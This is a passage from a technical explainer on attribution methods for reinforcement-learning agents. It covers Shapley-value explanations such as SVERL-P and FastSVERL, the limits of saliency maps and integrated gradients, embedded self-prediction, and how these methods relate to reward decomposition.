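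The researchers object that the vertical coordinate should also receive 0 if the explanation is about performance. An agent that couldn't see either coordinate would still move north from state 1 and collect 8 points. The −0.5 correctly shows that state 1 is half a step further from the goal than the average of the four states, but this doesn't affect which action to take.

Their noughts-and-crosses example has the opposite problem. The agent plays crosses against a perfect opponent and receives −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. If it plays perfectly, every game ends in a draw, so every state has a value of 0. In one position, the opponent is about to complete a line and the agent has to block it. All nine squares receive a Shapley value of 0, including the two opposing marks that make the block necessary.

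The researchers argue that the problem arises because the calculation hides features from the prediction but keeps the agent's policy fixed. Each state value is calculated as if the agent will see the whole board when it moves. If the agent couldn't see the opponent's marks, it might fail to block and lose the game, but the calculation leaves out this possibility.

Part of the difficulty comes from explaining a single value instead of a preference between actions. Shapley values are linear, so subtracting one action's values from another's explains the difference in their Q-values. On the grid, moving east wastes one move, so it is worth 7 in the bottom row and 8 in the middle row. North is better by 1 point in every state, so both coordinates receive 0 for this preference. In noughts and crosses, failing to block is worth −1 in this position, but the same move is harmless in other positions.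 The preference for blocking is therefore stronger here than on average, so some squares must receive credit to satisfy efficiency.

Subtracting the Q-value of another action doesn't always remove the problem. Moving south is worth 7 in both rows, so moving north is better by 1 point in the bottom row and by 2 in the middle row. The vertical coordinate again receives −0.5 in state 1 because the preference for north over south is weaker there, even though the best action is the same in both rows.

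### Hiding the feature from the agent

The Bath researchers' alternative, SVERL-P, measures how the agent would perform if it couldn't see the hidden features. SVERL stands for Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning, and the P stands for performance. When some features are hidden, the agent averages its usual action probabilities over all the states that match what it can see:

$$\pi_C(a \mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\pi(a \mid s') \mid s'_C = s_C\right]$$

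In the local version, the agent follows $\pi_C$ whenever it is in the state being explained and its normal policy everywhere else. The characteristic function is the reward the agent can expect from that state. On the first grid, both coordinates now receive 0. In noughts and crosses, the opponent's two marks receive the most credit.

A second grid shows how the calculation works when hiding a feature does change behaviour. It is two columns wide and four rows high, with no square above the bottom-left corner. An agent in that corner has to move east first, and then north three times. North is best everywhere else the agent goes. Beechey and colleagues give the expected reward from the corner:

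| Features visible in the corner | Chance of moving east | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/7 | 0 |
| Vertical only | 1/3 | 4 |
| Horizontal only | 1 | 6 |
| Both | 1 | 6 |

If the agent tries to move north in the corner, it loses a point and stays where it is. If it sees neither coordinate, it needs seven attempts on average to leave. The horizontal coordinate adds 6 points if it is added first and 2 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 4. The vertical coordinate adds 4 points if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 2.

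In the bottom-right square, the vertical coordinate has a Shapley value of about −0.17. Given only that it is in the bottom row, the agent is more likely to move east, which is the correct move in the corner but not in this square.

The global version of SVERL-P hides features in every state. On average across the states the agent visits, the horizontal coordinate contributes 1.43 points and the vertical coordinate 0.64.

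These results depend on how we assume the agent acts when information is missing. At the second junction in the road-sign example, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. One car might turn at random if it couldn't see the direction, while another might have learned that 2 miles means turning left. Direction would receive all 5 points of credit for the first car, but direction and distance would receive 2.5 each for the second. Both cars behave identically when they can see the whole sign, so we can't tell which assumption is right by watching them drive. Averaging over matching states is a reasonable default, and it gives the second car's result here.

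### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

The 2025 framework keeps the performance-based method, SVERL-P, as one of three kinds of explanation. SVERL-P explains an outcome, another kind explains behaviour, and the third explains a prediction. Each kind has its own characteristic function, and Shapley's axioms apply to all three.

At both junctions in the road-sign example, direction and distance receive equal credit, but the amount depends on the kind of explanation:

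| Junction | Behaviour (chance of the turn taken) | Outcome (expected points) | Prediction (estimated points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: right, 10 miles | +0.25 each | 0 each | −0.25 each |
| Second: left, 2 miles | +0.25 each | +2.5 each | +0.25 each |

At the first junction, the left and right routes to the destination are equally long. The sign affects which way the car turns but not how many points it earns. The sign also shows that the car is still far from its destination, which lowers the predicted value.

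An attribution of a Q-value belongs in the last column, because a Q-value is a prediction. It shows which features make the estimate higher or lower than average, assuming that the agent sees everything. Beechey and colleagues prove that, of all guesses of the full estimate from the known features, the on-manifold average has the smallest expected squared error. The zeros in noughts and crosses are therefore correct, since no square helps to predict a value that never changes. They are misleading only if someone reads them as reasons for a move.

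Earlier researchers had applied SHAP to the value functions of agents that control power grids and traffic signals. Within the framework, their results explain predictions under the assumption that features are independent.

Explanations of predictions can still contain clues about behaviour. In a dice game from the same paper, an agent rolls two dice and can re-roll either or both. After each decision, the game ends with probability one half, and the agent wins a point if the dice total at least 10. The best policy keeps fives and sixes and re-rolls everything else. With a 3 and a 6, the 3 has a value of −0.22 and the 6 has a value of +0.23. In every state of this game, a die has a negative value exactly when the agent should re-roll it. The researchers present this as a possible aid to control, but the first grid shows why it can't be a general rule.

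An engineer might want to rank features by their average Shapley value over many states. For predictions, Beechey and colleagues prove that this average is always zero if each state is weighted by how often the agent visits it. On the first grid, for example, the vertical coordinate receives −0.5 in the bottom row and +0.5 in the middle. Averaging absolute values avoids this cancellation. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) does so for agents that play Atari games, although it attributes their action choices instead of Q-values. One of the paper's Ms. Pac-Man agents always took the same action, so, as in noughts and crosses, there was no variation to divide among the features, and all of their values were negligible.

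People can also find plausible explanations for Shapley values that are wrong. The 2023 paper reported that, for a taxi that had to collect a passenger, the horizontal coordinate contributed less than the vertical one. The researchers explained that a taxi seeing only its horizontal coordinate could be penalized for trying to pick up the passenger in the wrong place. In 2025 they reported that they had accidentally swapped the two values. Their explanation had sounded plausible because it considered only some of the coalitions, while a Shapley value averages over all of them.

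### The cost of exact values

With *n* features, there are 2ⁿ coalitions, and each one needs an average over the states. The cost of one exact explanation therefore grows as

$$O(2^{n} \cdot |S|)$$

where |*S*| is the number of states. Eight features have 256 coalitions, 15 have 32,768, and 36 have about 69 billion. Outcomes cost even more, because each coalition requires working out how well an agent with those features hidden would perform.

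*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, introduced FastSVERL, which trains neural networks to estimate the values. For predictions it uses two networks. The first, the characteristic model, learns the result for each coalition. It receives a state in which an impossible value replaces each hidden feature, and it tries to predict *f*(*s*), the agent's estimate for the full state:

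$$L(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{C}\left[\left(f(s) - \hat{v}_s(C;\beta)\right)^2\right]$$

Different states look identical once some of their features are hidden, so the network can't predict each state's Q-value exactly. The output that minimises the squared error is the average of those Q-values, which is the on-manifold value the method needs.

The second network, the Shapley model, outputs one number per feature. It learns to make the numbers for the features in each coalition add up to that coalition's result:

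$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{C}\left[\left(\hat{v}_s(C) - \hat{v}_s(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in C}\hat{\phi}_i(s;\theta)\right)^2\right]$$

Training samples very small and very large coalitions more often, with weights that make the Shapley values the best solution. A final correction divides any remaining gap equally among the features, so that their values add up to the agent's estimate minus the baseline. The sum is then exact even if the individual values are wrong, just as an RDX can add up correctly when its heads are inaccurate.

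Once trained, the Shapley model explains another state in a single pass. Explaining outcomes requires an additional network that predicts the agent's reward for each combination of state and hidden features.

#### Accuracy in small games

The main accuracy test used a tiny version of Mastermind where the agent has two guesses to find a two-letter code. This version has 8 features and 53 states, so the researchers could calculate the exact values. Over 20 runs, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the behaviour model, the outcome model and the final Shapley values for outcomes. A squared error of 0.01 means a typical error of 0.1 points, and the game's total reward ranges from −2 to 1. The Shapley values were less accurate when the Shapley model learned from estimated coalition results instead of exact ones, because errors in the first network carried over to the second.

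A larger version with 15 features and over 100,000 states was about the limit of what could be calculated exactly, and even then exact calculation was feasible only for behaviour and predictions. The approximations also had low error on this version.

#### Training cost in large games

The researchers then trained the models on versions of Mastermind far too large for exact values. For explanations of predictions, the number of training updates stayed roughly the same as the game grew:

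| Features | States (at least) | Updates for the characteristic model | Updates for the Shapley model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 43 million | 1.08 million | 0.60 million |
| 30 | 3.5 billion | 1.07 million | 0.59 million |
| 36 | 280 billion | 0.99 million | 0.92 million |

This is good evidence that training remains practical, but not that the explanations are accurate. The networks stopped improving, but nobody could compare their outputs with the true values. The Shapley model's final prediction loss was between 0.15 and 0.18. Some of this loss may come from a poor fit, and some from features that matter only in combination, which separate credits can't fully reproduce. The researchers didn't record computing time, so we don't know how long training took or how much it cost.

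Explaining an agent that is still learning takes more work. When FastSVERL made only one or two updates per agent update, errors rose sharply as the policy improved. With 10 or 50 updates, errors stayed fairly low.

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* also describes a variant that omits the characteristic model to reduce computation. For each coalition, it picks one random past state that matches the known features and uses the agent's output there. A single sample is noisy, but the noise averages out over training. In the small Mastermind game, this variant halved the total training needed to explain behaviour and was as accurate as using exact coalition results. It saved little when explaining outcomes, where most of the computation goes into predicting the agent's reward.

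The variant relies on finding matching past states, which is easy in Mastermind because every feature has only a few possible values. A racing car's speed and position vary continuously, so the only stored state that matches the current one may be that state itself. Any single feature would then identify the state, and the first feature to join would receive all the credit. Since each feature joins first equally often, they would all receive the same Shapley value, whatever the network had learned. The researchers suggest training another model to generate realistic states in the gaps, which would add back some of the work that the variant saves.

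## Gradient attribution, and Q-values built from predictions

Exact Shapley values require evaluating a network on every combination of hidden features. Gradients take much less computation, because one backward pass through the network gives the slope of a Q-value with respect to every input. A saliency map displays these slopes as a heatmap, for example over the pixels of a game screen. A slope only measures how the Q-value would respond to a tiny change in an input, although people often read a bright region as the reason for an action. Integrated gradients instead measure how much each input contributes to the Q-value. Researchers at Oregon State University have used them to extend reward decomposition to Q-values that are not sums.

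### Slopes and contributions

For state *s* and action *a*, the plain gradient score of feature *i* is

$$g_i = \frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial s_i}$$

Suppose a Q-value equals 100*x* + *y*, with *x* at 0.01 and *y* at 5. The slopes are 100 and 1, so a saliency map makes *x* look a hundred times as important as *y*. But *x* adds only 1 point to the Q-value, while *y* adds 5. Multiplying each slope by the feature's value gives the right contributions here, because the function is linear.

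*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example that multiplication can't fix. A network with one input, *x*, outputs *x* up to 1 and stays at 1 for any larger input. Raising *x* from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so *x* gets no credit. A racing car's Q-value can flatten in the same way. Once an obstacle is too far away to matter, moving it slightly further doesn't change the Q-value, even though the distance is why the expected crash penalty is so low.

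Some saliency methods instead blur or cover part of the screen and record how the output changes. These larger changes to the input can reveal effects that the gradient misses where the output is flat, but they also produce screens that the agent never saw in training. Off-manifold sampling for Shapley values has the same problem.

### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Integrated gradients average the slope along a straight line from a baseline input, $\bar{s}$, to the actual input, and multiply the average by the change in the feature:

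$$\text{IG}_i(s) = (s_i - \bar{s}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial Q\big(\bar{s} + \alpha(s-\bar{s}),\,a\big)}{\partial s_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the one-input example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is the full change in the output. This always works, because integrating a function's slope along a path recovers the function's total change. The property is called completeness:

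$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(s) = Q(s,a) - Q(\bar{s},a)$$

In practice a program adds up the slopes at a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5 percent of the correct total, and they advise developers to check this and add more points if necessary.

The result depends on the baseline. Suppose a delivery robot is carrying three parcels and has enough charge for one delivery. Its Q-value is the smaller of the number of parcels and the number of deliveries it has charge for, which is 1. The table compares two baselines, both with zero parcels. For the Shapley values, hiding a feature means setting it to its baseline value.

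| Baseline | Method | Credit to charge | Credit to parcels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | Integrated gradients | +1 | 0 |
| No charge | Shapley values | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Charge for three deliveries | Integrated gradients | −0.8 | +1.8 |
| Charge for three deliveries | Shapley values | −1 | +2 |

Every row adds up to 1. Integrated gradients attribute the whole Q-value to the charge when the baseline is an empty battery, but give the same charge a negative attribution when the baseline is a well-charged one. Sundararajan and colleagues use the numbers in the first two rows to compare the methods, and they concede that preferring either result seems somewhat subjective.

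They recommend a baseline that gives an output near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image for a network that recognises objects. Both baselines in the table have a Q-value of zero, so the near-zero criterion can't be used to choose between them. A blank screen may also not be neutral for a game-playing agent. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) found in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that some agents gave strongly negative Q-values to screens on which the researchers had replaced every pixel.

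With a black baseline, integrated gradients also gives no credit to black pixels, however the network uses them, because the factor $s_i - \bar{s}_i$ is zero for those pixels. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, a gap in the wall shows the black background. The method could not credit the pixels in that gap even if the agent were aiming at it.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) connects the problem to what it means for a feature to be missing, since each baseline implicitly assumes an answer. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) describes one remedy, averaging the results from a black baseline and a white one, and proposes another that needs no separate baseline.

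Mathematical arguments for integrated gradients justify its way of dividing credit relative to a given baseline, but they don't determine which baseline to use. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that it was the only method of its kind to treat interchangeable inputs equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it offers new sets of axioms that do single out the method.

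### Testing the stories told from saliency maps

Saliency maps can give researchers useful leads. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) reports that several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents seemed to track the maze's corridors as a stand-in for Pac-Man's location. This observation prompted a check of the reward, and that check, rather than the map, showed that the agent received zero reward when a ghost caught it.

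Many researchers don't test the explanations they draw from saliency maps. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three such stories by changing the state of the game and making new maps, using gradients, blurring and the masking of whole objects. One popular story is that Breakout agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the bricks, which is often bright on the map. When the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the brightness did not reliably follow the tunnel. This is evidence against the story more than against the map, because an accurate map would show the same pattern for an agent that had learned to respond to one part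 of the screen.

The other two tests used Amidar, a maze game. On the map, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's character, which suggested that the agent used it as a guide. The researchers froze the score, reset it at intervals, randomised it or made it count down. All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, so the agent did depend on the score. But the score's brightness stayed close to its original pattern each time, so the map didn't show which changes would do the most harm. In the second test, enemies near the player seemed brighter than distant ones. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation between distance and brightness was close to zero, so the pattern was probably an illusion.

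*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a more serious case in Pong. Saliency maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play. But when the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible, the agents' scores fell to the level of random play. The opponent is programmed to follow the ball, so its paddle's vertical position is more than 99 percent correlated with the ball's, and the agents had learned to rely on that paddle.

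The researchers noticed the problem in a different kind of agent, whose decision tree compared the heights of the two paddles. After they removed the opponent from that agent's inputs, it could play both versions of the game. They conclude that their results cast doubt on both the faithfulness and the level of detail of saliency maps. The evidence is stronger on detail, because the maps correctly marked the opponent as relevant but didn't show that the agent would fail without it.

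Huber and colleagues most directly tested maps that explain Q-values, using DQN agents for four Atari games and five methods that make the maps by covering or blurring parts of the screen. They replaced the networks' learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output, to see whether the maps changed. Most did, with the exception of those from Noise Sensitivity, a method designed for game-playing agents, which depended little on the output layer. Noise Sensitivity added up changes in the values of all actions, and the problem largely disappeared when the researchers measured only the chosen action's value.

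They also covered the whole screen, then uncovered the pixels from most to least salient and measured how quickly the agent's output recovered. No method did well on every version of this test. In two games, random maps did slightly better than all five methods on one measure, but that result reversed when the maps were made by covering the screen in a different way.

A Q-value combines the value of the state with the advantage of the action, which is how much better the action is than the state's overall value. Huber and colleagues separated the two and found that the saliency methods that worked best for one did not work best for the other. Most methods regularly highlighted the displayed score, a good sign of how well the game was going. SARFA, the best method for the advantage, did not highlight the score in any map they examined. A saliency map of a Q-value can therefore show why the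 agent expects a good result without showing why it chose the action.

Gradient methods have had some success. In *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022) trained a Connect Four agent to play with some of the pieces' colours hidden. They then ran a tournament in which each saliency method chose which half of the colours the agent could see. Plain gradients finished in the weaker group, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, came last. But plain gradients were much better than sampled Shapley values at finding the three pieces that a winning move made into a row of four. The agent had learned to choose moves, and its outputs were close to random when most colours were hidden, which probably made the Shapley values less accurate.

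The best practical result comes from *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro, 2020). The researchers found plain gradients too noisy for debugging but had more success with guided backpropagation, which passes back only positive signals. One of their agents scored well despite programming errors. Its saliency maps showed strong but chaotic gradients in the part of the network that estimated the state's value, and there the researchers found two mistakes in how they had connected the layers. This supports Atrey and colleagues' view that saliency maps are useful for exploration, since the maps provided a lead that the researchers confirmed by inspecting the network.

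*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes the field's use of saliency maps as mainly exploratory, and tries to turn the maps into a quantitative tool. This is hard because nobody knows why a trained network produces its outputs, so researchers have no correct answer to compare a map with. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, rebuilt the Atari console in software that provides approximate gradients, and matched a reference emulator exactly on 64 games. Researchers can now check an attribution against the console's known workings, such as the path from the joystick to the screen. They still don't know the workings of an agent that plays on the console, so a method could pass this test and still fail on a Q-network.

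### Building the Q-value from predictions

Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, avoid pixels altogether. A designer chooses features that people understand, such as fuel use or damage to a base. The network has a head for each feature that predicts its discounted future total under the agent's greedy policy:

$$P_i(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t f_i(s_t,a_t)\;\middle|\; s_0=s,\ a_0=a\right]$$

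where $f_i$ is feature *i*. These heads work like Q-heads, except that they can predict anything measurable, not just rewards. A second network, *C*, combines the predictions into the Q-value:

$$Q(s,a) = C\big(P_1(s,a),\dots,P_n(s,a)\big)$$

This approach is called embedded self-prediction (ESP) because the predictions are embedded in the Q-value and concern the agent's own future behaviour. The definition is circular because the predictions and the policy depend on each other.

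The training algorithm, a variant of DQN, updates the two parts separately. Each head's target is the feature's current value plus the head's own discounted prediction for the next step, taken at the action with the highest Q-value, as in drQ. The combining network learns the Q-value from the reward in the usual way, and this update leaves the heads unchanged. If it changed them, a head labelled "fuel" could end up outputting any number that improved the Q-value, instead of a prediction about fuel.

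#### Splitting the preference

To explain why the agent prefers action *a* to action *b*, Lin, Lam and Fern apply integrated gradients to the combining network, with the rejected action's predictions as the baseline. Let $P(s,a)$ be the list of all predictions for an action and $\Delta_i = P_i(s,a) - P_i(s,b)$ the difference for feature *i*. The weight on each difference is the average slope of *C* between the two lists:

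$$\theta_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial C}{\partial P_i}\Big(P(s,b) + \alpha\,\big[P(s,a)-P(s,b)\big]\Big)\,d\alpha$$

As α goes from 0 to 1, the output of *C* moves from $Q(s,b)$ to $Q(s,a)$. By the chain rule, its rate of change at each point is the sum of each slope times $\Delta_i$. Integrating this rate gives

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,b) = \sum_i \theta_i\,\Delta_i$$

The parts therefore add up exactly to the preference, which makes the explanation sound. (The software approximates the integral with 30 steps, so its sums can be slightly off.)

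If *C* is linear, its slopes are constant, and each $\theta_i$ is the weight $w_i$. If the features are also the rewards from separate channels, and the weights are the designer's, each part is $w_c\,[Q_c(s,a) - Q_c(s,b)]$. This is the RDX from reward decomposition, with each difference multiplied by its channel's weight.

The non-linear version can split rewards that a sum of channels can't. For example, the robot described earlier earns 10 points only if a parcel arrives both on time and undamaged. Its heads could predict the chance of each, and the combining network could learn to multiply the two chances together and scale the result by 10.

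| | On time | Undamaged | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred action | 0.9 | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| Rejected action | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Difference | +0.4 | −0.2 | +1.4 |
| Average slope | 7 | 7 | |
| Contribution | +2.8 | −1.4 | +1.4 |

The robot prefers the first action because its better punctuality adds 2.8 points, while its extra risk of damage subtracts only 1.4. Reward decomposition would need a single channel for the combined condition, so it could show only the net advantage of 1.4 points.

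When a user asks why the agent chose one action over another, the rejected action can serve as the baseline, so no artificial neutral input is needed. The straight path between the two actions' predictions is still a convention. Predictions partway along it may not match any action the agent could take, and another path could give different attributions.

### Results in three games

Lin, Lam and Fern tested ESP on three tasks. In Lunar Lander, the heads predicted eight features, including changes in distance and speed, engine use and a safe landing. In CartPole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced, the heads predicted either time spent in safe regions or changes in position and angle. Tug of War is a strategy game the team built in StarCraft 2, in which two players buy units that march along two lanes. A player wins by destroying either enemy base. If neither player has done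 so after 40 rounds, the player with the weakest base loses.

CartPole gives 1 point per step, and Tug of War gives 1 point for a win and nothing else. Neither reward has separate terms to use as channels, so ordinary reward decomposition would explain little. ESP can still explain a preference in these tasks because its features don't have to be rewards.

The researchers compared ESP with two DQN agents over ten training runs with different random seeds. One, DQN-full, had the same layers as ESP but wasn't trained to make the feature predictions. The other, vanilla DQN, fed the raw input directly into the combining network.

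| Task | ESP compared with DQN |
|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | No significant difference near the end of training |
| CartPole | No significant difference near the end of training |
| Tug of War, 17 features | Won nearly every game and was the most stable agent; DQN-full never learned |
| Tug of War, 131 features | Did at least as well as DQN; DQN-full learned more slowly |

This is good evidence that ESP need not make an agent worse. DQN-full failed with 17 features, and the researchers suspect that squeezing all the information through 17 numbers made learning too hard. Yet ESP learned well through the same bottleneck once it had training targets for those numbers. The Tug of War agents trained against a single fixed opponent, so their win rates don't show how well they would do against others.

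To check the predictions, the researchers took states from the agent's own play and simulated what followed each possible action, including those the agent rejected. They then compared the resulting feature totals with the heads' predictions. The average squared error was small by the end of training in all three tasks. In CartPole it started low, because outcomes are easy to predict when an agent always fails quickly, and rose sharply before falling. Despite the low average error, the 131-feature agent sometimes predicted a negative number of surviving units.

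#### Flaws in the agents

Many of the explanations matched common sense. In one state, the lander was falling fast and rotating clockwise. The agent preferred the main engine to the left engine mainly because of speed and the chance of landing safely. The MSX contained only the landing feature. The left engine would have made the rotation worse.

Other explanations exposed mistakes. A CartPole agent near the right end of the track correctly pushed left, mainly because of its position. The researchers then reversed the sign of every input, which put the cart near the left end. The agent still pushed left, towards the edge, and the pole's angle dominated the explanation. The agent had not learned how dangerous the left edge was, presumably because it had rarely been there in training.

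In Tug of War, the 17-feature agent faced a large attack in the bottom lane from an opponent it had not trained against. It had enough money to defend but bought only one building there, and lost. The explanation showed that the agent predicted that a larger purchase would protect the bottom base, but gave more weight to the damage it predicted it would do later in the top lane. The researchers found that it had never lost to such an attack in training, and they suggested training it against more varied opponents.

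The researchers selected these individual examples and did not report retraining either agent to confirm the diagnosis. Still, the explanations led to more specific hypotheses than a bright patch on a screen would. For example, an engineer can test whether more practice near the left edge changes the weight on the cart's position.

### When training converges

Lin, Lam and Fern prove convergence for a version of ESP that uses tables instead of neural networks. The greedy policy converges to the optimal one with probability 1, and the feature predictions end up within any chosen margin of their correct values. The usual conditions for Q-learning have to hold, and the algorithm must keep its targets fixed long enough between refreshes. It is not known whether the algorithm would converge if it refreshed them at every step.

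The proof also requires a function, *h*, that sorts the predictions into a finite number of cells and assigns each cell one Q-value. A small enough change in the predictions must not move them to another cell. If there is more than one cell, some possible predictions lie on a boundary and fail this condition, but the proof applies it only to the values that the updates are approaching.

The most demanding condition is called Bellman sufficiency. Let $P^{+}$ and $Q^{+}$ be the predictions and Q-values after one exact update. For any two state-action pairs, and at any stage of learning,

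$$h\big(P^{+}(s,a)\big) = h\big(P^{+}(\tilde{s},\tilde{a})\big) \;\Rightarrow\; Q^{+}(s,a) = Q^{+}(\tilde{s},\tilde{a})$$

In other words, actions with the same predicted features must have the same value. If the delivery robot predicted only punctuality, a careful route and a rough one could have identical predictions but different values, and no combining function could produce both values. The theorem doesn't cover the neural networks in the experiments.

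### Choosing the features

The features must capture enough about the future to determine the Q-value and also mean something to people. These aims can conflict. A single feature equal to the reward would be enough for learning, but its total would just be the Q-value.

Lin, Lam and Fern argue that the extra work is often worthwhile, because many applications already have meaningful features and the alternative is a heatmap that people have to interpret themselves. They suggest starting with the conditions that can end an episode, then adding the state variables and the quantities used to calculate the reward. This was easy in their three tasks, where the simulator supplied the variables. It would be harder for an agent that sees only camera images, since someone would have to measure each feature during training.

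Adding features makes the predictions more likely to be sufficient, but it also makes explanations longer. For the 131-feature agent, the researchers had to divide the chart into 11 groups, and they relied on the MSX for a quick reading. A missing feature is harder to notice than a long explanation. If no head predicts an outcome, that outcome can affect the Q-value only through features that correlate with it, and the explanation will attribute its effect to those features.

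## The same decision explained both ways

Reward decomposition and Shapley values usually give different numbers for the same decision, and both can be correct. They differ mostly because reward decomposition assigns credit to reward channels, while Shapley values usually assign it to features. If Shapley values are computed over reward channels instead, and the agent keeps its policy, they equal the channel Q-values. They generally don't if the agent may learn a new policy for each set of rewards.

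| Explanation | Question it answers | What changes in the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Channel Q-values and the RDX | Which rewards does the agent expect? | Nothing, because the parts already exist |
| Shapley values of a Q-value | Which features move the estimate away from its average? | The features available for the prediction, but not the policy |
| SVERL-P | How much does the agent's performance depend on seeing each feature? | The features the agent can see, and so its actions |
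| Gradient | How quickly would the estimate change if a feature changed slightly? | One feature, by a tiny amount |
| Influence metric | How much does each reward affect the choice of action? | The rewards that count when the agent adjusts its action |

The same feature can receive positive or negative credit depending on which quantity is being explained. In one Mastermind game that Beechey and colleagues describe, the two-letter code consists of As and Bs, and the agent loses a point for each wrong guess. The agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the right place, which leaves AB and BA. This clue receives large positive credit for the agent's next guess and for the reward it can expect to collect, because it narrows down the codes. But it receives large negative credit for the predicted reward, because a clue of 0 would have left only BB. Reward decomposition would add nothing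 here, since every lost point comes from the same penalty.

The tool by Kim and colleagues also explains inputs and rewards separately. For inputs, it uses DeepSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by passing contributions back through the layers of a network. A user can get these values alongside a split by reward, but can't tell from the two which input affected which reward.

### With a fixed policy, the bars are Shapley values

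To compare the methods directly, let the reward channels be the players. The following proof is worked out from the definitions, not quoted from a paper. For a coalition *C*, the result of the game is the reward that the agent expects when only the channels in *C* count:

$$v_{\pi}(C) = \sum_{c \in C} w_c\, Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The agent follows π throughout, so leaving out a channel changes its score but not its behaviour. When channel *c* joins a coalition that doesn't yet include it, the result changes by

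$$v_{\pi}(C \cup \{c\}) - v_{\pi}(C) = w_c\, Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)$$

This change is the same for every coalition, so its average over all orders of joining is the same too:

$$\phi_c(v_{\pi}) = w_c\, Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)$$

When all weights are 1, each channel's Shapley value equals its Q-value. For the delivery robot driving around the crowded square, the parcel channel adds 9 points whether it is included first or last, and the battery channel always subtracts 8.

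Integrated gradients give the same result when the inputs are the channel Q-values and the baseline is zero for each. The function is now just the weighted sum, whose slope for channel *c* is $w_c$ everywhere:

$$\text{IG}_c = \big(Q_c^{\pi}(s,a) - 0\big)\int_0^1 w_c\, d\alpha = w_c\, Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)$$

When the baseline is the rejected action's channel Q-values, the result is the weighted RDX, as it was for ESP with a linear combining network. Any other path between the two actions would give the same result.

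Crediting channels instead of features also avoids two problems. Leaving out a channel only drops a term from a sum, so an engineer doesn't have to choose a replacement input. The engineer also doesn't have to evaluate every coalition, because a given channel adds the same amount to every coalition it joins.

The heads can be inaccurate even when the equivalence holds. In the gold and treasure example, HRA's values for waiting, 9 and 8.1, are the correct Shapley values of its total, 17.1, but that total is incorrect.

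The two kinds of explanation still use different baselines, zero for channels and the average Q-value for features. For example, in the small grid where the vertical coordinate received −0.5, the Q-value of 8 would split by channel into +10 for the goal and −2 for two moves.

### If the agent can learn a new policy

Now suppose the agent can find the best policy for each set of rewards. The result of the game becomes

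$$v_{*}(C) = \max_{\pi} \sum_{c \in C} w_c\, V_c^{\pi}(s)$$

where $V_c^{\pi}(s)$ is the reward from channel *c* that the agent expects if it follows π from state *s*. In the gold and treasure example, where the agent can take only one prize, the results are:

| Rewards that count | Best choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Any | 0 |
| Gold only | Take the gold | 10 |
| Treasure only | Take the treasure | 9 |
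| Both | Take the gold | 10 |

Gold adds 10 points if it joins first and 1 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 5.5. Treasure adds 9 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 4.5. For the action of taking the gold, accurate Q-heads give 10 and 0. Both pairs add up to 10. (This comparison is a worked example, like the proof above.)

The difference comes from an interaction between the rewards. *CO-GRAFT* (2026), which studies how reinforcement learning improves the separate roles within a search agent, uses a formula that makes such interactions explicit:

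$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{m(T)}{|T|}$$

Here *m*(*T*) is what remains of the result for *T* after subtracting the terms of all smaller groups within it. Gold alone has a term of 10 and treasure alone has a term of 9. Together they are worth 10 instead of 19, so their joint term is −9. The Shapley value divides this loss equally, which turns 10 and 9 into 5.5 and 4.5. With a fixed policy, every joint term is zero, so the Shapley values equal the individual terms.

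The pair (10, 0) is a forecast of what the agent will collect. The pair (5.5, 4.5) divides the best achievable score among the rewards that make it possible. Treasure receives credit because it would be a good fallback, even though the agent will never take it. A designer might want other numbers again:

| Question | Gold | Treasure |
|---|---|---|
| How much will the greedy agent collect from this reward? | 10 | 0 |
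| How much could an agent collect if only this reward counted? | 10 | 9 |
| How much lower would the best score be without this reward? | 1 | 0 |
| What is this reward's average contribution over both orders of joining? | 5.5 | 4.5 |

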